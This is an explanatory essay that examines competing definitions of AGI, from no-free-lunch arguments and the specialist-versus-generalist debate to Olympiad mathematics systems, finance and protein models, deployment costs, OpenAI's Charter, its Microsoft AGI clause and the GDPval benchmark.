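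The claims that true generality is infeasible and that specialists outperform generalists both rely on the "no-free-lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. In a version for learning from examples, each input in a finite set has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees some of the labels and has to predict the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half on the labels it has not seen.

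Three inputs can be labeled in eight ways. Suppose a learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. A learner called the Repeater predicts that the third label will equal the second, and one called the Switcher predicts that it will differ.

| Labels seen | Hidden label | Repeater | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
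| 0, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right in four cases out of eight. No other rule would do better, because the rows come in pairs with the same visible labels and opposite hidden ones, so any prediction is right for exactly one row of each pair.

Now suppose the inputs are three consecutive days, labelled by whether it rains, in a place where the weather changes at most once in three days. The sequences 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 no longer occur. The Repeater is right in four of the remaining six cases and the Switcher in two, so a little structure in the world is enough to make one learner better than the other.

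Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, cite a sharpened theorem that gives the exact condition for search problems. All search algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the inputs always gives another function in the set. The six weather sequences fail this condition, since shuffling 0, 0, 1 can give the excluded 0, 1, 0. Of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight sequences, only 15 are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint report that such sets are a negligible fraction in general and that the problem classes people face in practice are unlikely to be among them.

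Treating all functions as equally likely also means averaging mostly over noise, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out. Random strings of bits can rarely be compressed. Under a bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits, whereas ordinary photographs and texts can be shortened by far more. The same paper argues that real learning problems share much structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

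People have long used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that there can be no general-purpose algorithm. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler problems are more likely. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler problems more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of a structureless world absurd for any real situation.

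*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a stronger version of the theorem that needs no averaging, in which every learner fails on some task that another learner can master. One such task is to predict a sequence in which each new bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. If the learner is a computer program, the sequence is computable, so a different program can predict it perfectly. This rules out a learner that masters every learnable task, but it is hard to see why failing at this particular task would matter unless an opponent were trying to outguess the learner.

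The theorem therefore refutes the goal of doing literally everything, but not the goal of doing most of what people do. It proves that a learner must make assumptions, but an assumption as broad as "the world is mostly regular" may serve for thousands of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but some tasks share skills. For example, a person who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for law, medicine and cooking.

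Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence on interference between tasks, which some large models reduce by sending each input to specialised groups of parameters, as the translation system Drexler cited did. They argue that, because of this interference, a system that handles both protein folding and laundry folding will not match a protein specialist. They accept AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect future protein systems to need less built-in knowledge of proteins but still gain from concentrating on them. They allow an exception for a joint system that specialises internally, which is a large exception because a developer could still sell such a system as one general product. Only trials can establish how much a separate specialist would gain over it.

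### General or universal

LeCun had made the argument in public before the paper appeared. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025, he called general intelligence "complete BS". He said people seem general to themselves because they can consider only the problems they can imagine (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he considers brains and today's foundation models approximate examples. He answered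 the chess argument by saying that although Carlsen plays imperfectly, humans invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of generality. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and say it wouldn't matter if brains were, because people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

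Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory can compute anything computable, but it doesn't learn anything until someone writes the right program. "Enough time and data" also covers both a child who learns a game in an afternoon and a machine that needs a million rounds, without distinguishing between them.

But the answer relies on counting problems that nobody needs to solve. A row of 20 switches can be set in 2^20 ways, about a million, so there are 2^(2^20) different rules for assigning yes or no to each setting, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Almost all of these rules are random tables with no pattern to learn, and no person or computer can represent more than a tiny fraction of them. Hassabis's point about invention is more useful because it concerns tasks that mattered to people and that evolution had not prepared them for.

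### Whether SAI is AGI under another name

A system that could learn anything important quickly would satisfy many people who want AGI. Morris and colleagues already include learning new skills in the general column of their grid. Goldfeder and colleagues say they differ from Chollet mainly in that he calls such an ability general and measures it against humans.

In some ways SAI is the harder goal. Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" only has to match the median skilled adult, but SAI has to be able to surpass humans at any task they can do, and to go beyond those tasks. The paper's abstract limits this to important tasks, but the formal definition doesn't, so it brings back much of the breadth that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise in others.

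The two camps also want similar research. Hassabis told a Davos audience in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). He lists world models and continual learning (the ability to keep learning while in use) among the missing pieces (Bouchard, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also names learning from experience as a gap (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

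SAI might still differ from AGI if a developer built one fast, general learner, trained one copy on proteins and another on laundry, and released the copies as separate specialised products, much as in Drexler's services. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to proposing this when they recommend composing specialised modules, but their definition and metric describe one agent that keeps acquiring skills. On that reading, SAI is a demanding form of AGI, measured by how fast it learns.

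### Six traps

Changing the definition of the goal would not satisfy Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, who object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* to steering the field by one goal at all. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term and assume that they share a goal when they don't.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts let researchers run experiments that could never prove them wrong and decide afterwards what the results mean.
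- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: money, luck or fashion leads a field to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own, such as the top score on a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder.
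- Normalised exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out communities and experts who could improve them.

The SAI proposal risks at least two of these problems. Goldfeder and colleagues postpone the question of which tasks are useful, a clear case of generality debt. They also treat the answer as a detail, although whoever decides which tasks are useful also decides what the system will learn.

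Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers pursue many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. Funders would spread computing power more evenly over different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. A cancer researcher and a translator could then each say what a successful tool would do, and someone could check whether the tool did it.

A defender of the single target can reply that the traps are not unique to AGI, since researchers chase benchmark scores in narrow fields too, and a specific goal can also be badly chosen. They can also adopt a better definition of AGI with measurable steps, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this might help, but they think AGI appeals to people as a single unifying vision, which works against specific and varied goals, and that the term is too tied to hype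 to rescue. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better purpose than AGI but even less specific, so it would need to be defined just as carefully.

The argument for spreading resources is the strongest part of the case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, but it depends on how research produces advances. If one very large model produces advances that ten smaller projects could not, dividing the money would mean losing them. If researchers are unsure which approach will work, putting most of the money into one is risky. A single laboratory can more reasonably take that risk with its own money than a whole field can.

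### Systems that someone can specify and check

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) start from engineering and define a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many different tasks. By this definition, even a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only one service. El-Mhamdi and Tighanimine also co-wrote the paper on the six traps.

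Like Drexler, El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour modules with known jobs that engineers can test separately. The hash function SHA-256, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, does a single job. Cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and much of modern software relies on it. Engineers who know a module's job can also work out which permissions it needs. A model that only summarises documents does not need a webcam or an internet connection, and if an attacker takes it over, its few permissions limit the damage.

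El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to go beyond specialising modules and specify precisely what each one does well and what it cannot do safely. In some programming languages, developers can write part of this specification into the code, and the compiler will reject a program that violates it before it runs. Newer cryptographic methods might let a company prove that it trained a model only on lawfully obtained data, without revealing the data.

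They take the arguments for generality seriously, including one based on Stein's paradox in statistics. When three or more unrelated quantities are estimated from noisy measurements, under standard assumptions, a method that combines all the measurements has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are. This seems to support learning from everything at once, but the guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any one quantity may get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result also doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that the data are safe. Attackers can hide false examples more easily in a huge, varied collection, and large models have more parameters for those examples to distort.

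The proposal's own definition of specialisation weakens this reply, because a system with trillions of parameters that provides only one service counts as specialised and still has the same problem. The security benefit of narrow permissions follows from that definition, but the benefit of a smaller model and cleaner data doesn't.

People cannot always specify a narrow task either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that a complete formal description of a good translation or a helpful e-mail draft might need more than a million lines of code, and that people disagree about what counts as hate speech. For such tasks, the researchers propose specifying who decides. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a non-profit organisation had a say in an algorithm that allocated food donations.

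A defender of general systems can accept most of this and still apply the specification to a model's output or permissions rather than to the model itself. If a general model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small, specialised program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. A company can likewise give a general model only the permissions that one job requires. Checking the output works only where someone can write the checker. Nobody has one for translation, where a specialised translator is as hard to verify as a general model.

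## Specialist and general systems tried on the same problems

Mathematics is one of the fields where a program can check the work. Developers have tried both specialised and general systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which gives school students six problems a year, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind finished one point short of a gold-medal score. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working in ordinary language, reached gold-medal scores.

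### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof worked on problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the current assumptions and the claims that still need a proof. A move is a short command, such as one that splits a claim into cases. Each move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

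A network with 3 billion parameters generates possible next steps in a proof and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program uses these estimates to decide which sequences of steps to explore, much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did with moves in chess.

The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. There were too few Lean problems for it to practise on, so the team adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This practice took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

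For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the exam by generating variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practising on them before returning to the original. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem, and 58.3% when this extra training used an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Even with this training, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory.

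Geometry went to a separate system because Lean's library lacked much of what Olympiad geometry needs. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like the first AlphaGeometry, pairs a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules until it can derive no more facts from the diagram. Proofs often need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention, so when the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests one and the engine tries again. To train the model, the team generated random diagrams, let the engine derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. This produced about 300 million theorems without any human-written problems.

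For the 2024 competition, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then took two to three days to solve each of three problems, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so the total was 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold threshold.

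### Gold in ordinary language

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Deep Think is a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs and gave them 35 points, for five perfect solutions out of six. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, after former medallists it had recruited graded its model's proofs. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both models solved the same five problems (Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The two years had different problems, and the seven-point gain equals one problem, so the higher score matters less than no longer needing translators or extra days.

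This result does not establish that general intelligence beats specialisation, because outsiders could not tell how much mathematics OpenAI had used in training. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that the company had achieved it "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing during the exam (quoted by Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). But a general training method can still use a great deal of mathematics, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* points out that OpenAI did not give the technical details.

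*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning with data on problem-solving and theorem-proving, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system. Gemini worked without a formal language but still had a lot of mathematics-specific preparation.

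The 2024 systems weren't purely specialist either. They relied on Gemini for practice problems and candidate answers, and AlphaGeometry 2's language model used Gemini's architecture.

### Fifty geometry problems

A cleaner comparison uses the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi and colleagues turned into a set of 50. Zhao, Shen and colleagues later tested InternGeometry, a general language model adapted to work with a symbolic engine, on the same set (*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

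| System | Kind | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1; Gemini's "thinking" model | General language models | 0 each |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | Fixed rules | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry, first version | Specialist | 27 |
| Average human gold medallist | | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialist | 42 |
| SeedGeometry | Specialist | 43 |
| InternGeometry | General model, further trained on geometry, with an engine | 44 |

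InternGeometry proposes a claim or a new point, reads the engine's response and tries again, for up to 200 steps. It keeps a short record of what has worked so that it doesn't repeat itself. It did much worse when Zhao and colleagues let it add points but not test intermediate claims.

The general system was trained on about 13,000 geometry examples, 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry 2. This comparison overstates the general approach's data efficiency because it leaves out everything the underlying 32-billion-parameter model had already learned. The model also gets up to 256 attempts at each problem. The engine rejects false proofs, so extra attempts don't let wrong answers through, but they do take more computation.

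Specialist systems can also need very little computation. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which chooses extra points by simple rules of thumb. It solved 28 problems from an easier set of 30, and the 2024 and 2025 competition problems in under 20 seconds each. Adding points at random solved 25 of the 30, as many as the first AlphaGeometry did with its trained language model, so the deduction engine was evidently responsible for much of the early success.

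AlphaGeometry 2's developers also tested directly whether broader training helped. They trained some language models from scratch on geometry and started others from Gemini models that had already been trained on mathematics in ordinary language. The results were similar, although the models learned slightly different skills and solved more problems when used together. With 300 million geometry theorems to learn from, the models apparently gained little from general mathematical training. InternGeometry, which was trained on 13,000 examples, depended on what its base model had already learned.

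### AI mathematics in late 2026

The Olympiad no longer separates the best systems from one another. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has harder problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched its most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the level saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the benchmark between the two tests, but such corrections could not account for a rise this large.

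A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a correct argument. This matters more for the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that one claimed result, a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure.

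Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In 2024, AlphaProof searched for proofs inside Lean, whereas here a language model produces the mathematics and Lean only checks it.

### BloombergGPT and small tuned models

Finance has plenty of private data for training specialist systems. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Roughly half of its training data came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over decades, and the rest was general text. BloombergGPT beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks and did no worse on general ones.

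GPT-4 appeared in the same month. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required multi-step arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. A much simpler statistical program trained on such agreements beat both by more than 20 points on that task.

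This comparison mixes the effects of specialisation and size. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training data, and GPT-4 may have been trained on many financial reports. Still, the result shows how quickly a specialist system can lose its lead when its tasks require reasoning, which developers of general systems are improving for all their customers at once.

Private data remains a reason to specialise. Belova and colleagues point out that hospitals, law firms and engineering companies hold valuable documents they never publish. But a company can often give a general model the relevant document when somebody asks a question, instead of training a new model on the whole archive.

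Small models do better when the task is narrow and stays the same. For *LoRA Land* (2024), researchers at Predibase, which sells fine-tuning, fine-tuned ten small models for each of 31 tasks. The 310 specialists, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, scored on average 10 points higher than GPT-4, which was given instructions but not fine-tuned. Today's general models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the size of that gap is out of date. The experiment still shows that a company with one repetitive task, such as labeling a million documents, may not need a general model.

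### AlphaFold and Gato

General models have not replaced specialists in predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses these patterns to predict where the protein's atoms sit in space, and its developers could check the predictions against structures measured in laboratories. Ordinary text contains very little of this information, and sentences are poorly suited to recording the coordinates of thousands of atoms.

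AlphaFold has still become broader. Its 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it beat several tools that handle only one of these combinations. The same physics governs all of them, so it made more sense to cover them in one model than to add an unrelated subject such as law.

General models use such specialists as tools. In the "Virtual Lab", which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, language-model agents planned a search for small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They designed 92 candidates using a version of AlphaFold and two other protein programs, and two of the candidates bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. The agents had to choose which program to run and how to use its output, but not predict any structures themselves. This arrangement resembles the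 societies of domain-specific models that Belova and colleagues propose, except that a large general model directs the specialists.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to train one network on very different tasks. It converted text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into a single stream of tokens, and learned just over 600 tasks with one set of parameters. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, a commentary from that year, says Gato generally performed worse than single-function models. DeepMind reported that it reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. That breadth is impressive, but half of an expert's score would be too low for most jobs.

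### When learning together helps

In one of DeepMind's experiments with Gato, training on some tasks made the system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. The researchers trained versions of the network on different mixtures of data and then adapted each to a new task. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training did better than the pretrained ones. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from the other data.

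A small calculation shows when sharing pays. Two hospitals each want to estimate how long their patients take to recover. Each has records of n patients, individual recovery times vary with standard deviation σ, and the hospitals' true averages differ by d days. If the first hospital uses only its own records, its expected squared error is σ²/n. If it pools the records and uses the joint average, the error is

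σ²/(2n) + d²/4

The first term is smaller because there are twice as many patients. The second is the error added by including patients who are different. Pooling is better when d² is less than 2σ²/n. If σ is ten days and each hospital has 50 patients, pooling helps as long as the averages differ by less than two days. With 5,000 patients each, the limit falls to a fifth of a day.

So sharing helps most when tasks are alike or data are scarce, and a specialist with enough data of its own has less to gain. The geometry results fit this pattern. So does programming, which, like mathematics, requires long chains of exact steps. Two months after the Olympiad, Gemini reached gold-medal level at the finals of an international programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say this built directly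 on the mathematics result. They don't separate skills that carried over from training methods the team reused, so the result is only weak evidence of transfer.

Unlike the joint average, a large network can distinguish between patients from the two hospitals and learn both what the hospitals have in common and how they differ. This reduces negative transfer but takes more parameters, which makes each use of the network more expensive for its owner.

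A program that checks answers helps train both specialist and general systems. It let AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 practise on millions of problems without human solutions, and developers of general models now use the same kind of feedback in reinforcement learning environments. Where such a program exists, a specialist system keeps its advantage only until a developer of general models decides that the domain is worth training on.

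### What it costs to share one model

The main economic argument for one general model is that its developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every use. A specialist needs its own data, tests and maintenance. If these cost F dollars, and each request costs c_g dollars on the general model and c_s on the specialist, the specialist saves money after

F / (c_g − c_s)

requests, provided that it does the job equally well. For example, if a specialist costs $50,000 to build and reduces the price of a request from 2 cents to 0.1 cents, it pays for itself after about 2.6 million requests. An insurer might reach that in a month, and a small law firm never would.

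*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run per request than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper argues for small models, and its estimate doesn't include the cost of finding and correcting extra mistakes.

O'Reilly asks how many specialised models the world can support, and suggests that a psychotherapy bot might pay for itself while a bot for news about religious institutions might not. Specialised models also lose value over time. If a better general model comes out after 1.5 million requests, the owner in the example above will not yet have recovered the $50,000 and may have to rebuild the specialised model on a newer base model.

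Training costs can also determine who can build a specialist system. Hubert and colleagues think AlphaProof's mathematical training was probably too expensive for most academic groups. HAGeo needed no such training, but it works only because Euclidean geometry has a compact set of rules that people have already written down.

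## OpenAI's target: "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition describes a result that ought to show up in the labour market, without naming any mental abilities or way of learning. That makes it sound easier to check than most definitions of AGI.

The Charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialists, such as Drexler's services or the societies of small models that Belova and colleagues propose, could qualify if its members together did most of the work. A contract OpenAI signed with Microsoft a year later refers to "a highly autonomous system", which only a single system can satisfy. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it determines whether AGI in OpenAI's sense has to be one general system.

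### Most of which work?

"Most" means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify how to measure the share of work. Suppose a company employs ten warehouse workers at $40,000 a year and three engineers at $150,000. A system that outperforms the engineers but can't do the warehouse work outperforms people at 53% of the company's work if measured by wages, and at 23% if measured by number of workers.

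The answer can differ even more depending on whether one counts tasks or jobs. If each of 100 jobs has ten equally valuable tasks, and software beats people at nine of the ten in every job, then the software outperforms humans at 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs.

The other words in the definition also need interpreting. "Outperform" could mean beating the median worker or the best one, and it could refer to quality alone or to quality for the price. Morris and colleagues' grid uses percentiles and covers only non-physical tasks. The Charter doesn't specify a percentile or exclude physical work, so a system might need robots to qualify, since cooks, nurses and builders all do economically valuable work. If wages are the measure of value, care for an elderly parent counts when a nursing home charges for it but not when the parent's own child provides it unpaid.

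### The farming example

In the 1820s, roughly three in four American workers farmed. Today fewer than one in fifty do, because tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines now do most of that work. Other machines spin thread and weave cloth. Machines already outperform humans at most of the work that was economically valuable 200 years ago, but people don't consider those machines generally intelligent.

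A tractor needs a driver, so it isn't "highly autonomous", but autonomy alone wouldn't make it general. Automatic telephone exchanges run unattended and replaced hundreds of thousands of switchboard operators, and nobody calls them general either.

The bigger problem is that the weights in the task distribution change. In a simplified economy, farm work received 75% of all pay 200 years ago and receives 1% today, and machines beat people only at farm work. These machines outperform people at 75% of valuable work under the old weights, but at 1% under today's.

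Automation changes how much economic value each kind of work has. Employers stop paying people for work that a machine does better and more cheaply, and those people find other work. The price of the automated product also falls, so customers spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on things that still take human time, such as nursing. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are currently paid to do, then as developers automate that work, the target shifts to whatever people are still paid to do.

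If the list of work is fixed, say as every task that Americans were paid for in 2018, a developer could in principle finish it and would need only breadth. If the list changes as new kinds of work appear, a system can keep doing more than half of the work only if it learns new kinds at least as fast as people do, which is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. The Charter's wording fits both readings, so it doesn't settle whether AGI must be able to learn new work.

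A fixed list is still more useful for some purposes, such as judging how automation would affect current workers. The shift out of farming took generations, but if software took over half of today's paid tasks in five years, many workers would have no time to move into new occupations, and the eventual adjustment of the weights would do little to help them.

### The Microsoft agreement

A lot of money depended on this definition for about seven years. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Their 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is the Charter's wording in the singular.

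In 2023, VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website, the six members of the company's nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. The board could thus have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, a licence to new systems by ruling that they outperformed humans at "most" work, even though there was no agreed way to measure this.

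The two companies apparently looked for a definition that was easier to measure. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI was then losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

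Profit doesn't measure how many kinds of work a system can do or how well it does them, although auditors can check it. A program that can only design drugs might earn $100 billion. A system that could do every office job would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

OpenAI and Microsoft both had doubts about treating AGI as a single event, but their next contract still depended on an AGI milestone. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast that claiming such a milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March OpenAI described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", as The Decoder noted.

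Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same announcement of the new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or until 2030, whichever came first, and its exclusive rights would also last until AGI. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The announcement named no panel members and no test for them to apply, so an expert who counted tasks and another who counted jobs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

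On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Their amended agreement of 27 April removed most of the reason for having either. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032 but loses exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced these terms in matching statements.

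Neither statement mentions AGI or the panel, so the end of the clause has to be inferred. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers it from the words about technology progress. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) goes further and reports that the panel no longer exists. The inference is strong for the payments and the product licence, which now have fixed end dates, but weaker for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the April statements don't mention.

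OpenAI has also given the term AGI less prominence elsewhere. Its current governance page, *Our structure*, still gives the mission as AGI that benefits all of humanity, but no longer says that the board decides when AGI has arrived. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published in April 2026 focus more on the present than the Charter did.

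### GDPval

A panel would have needed measurements, and OpenAI's own researchers had published some a month before the panel was announced. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on samples of real office work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose up to five mainly digital occupations, those with the highest total pay.

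OpenAI used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to decide which occupations were digital. A language model labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks weighted more heavily. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design drawing. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

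For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score rests on 1,980 comparisons. The experts could sometimes guess the source of a piece of work, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally included its own name.

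The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human expert's. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to look at its pages before submitting them. The new instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

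Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit 47.6% unless they counted differently. Counting comparisons can give a different result from counting tasks. A model that wins six comparisons out of ten on every task wins 60% of the comparisons but comes out ahead on 100% of the tasks. The Charter's "most" could refer to either number.

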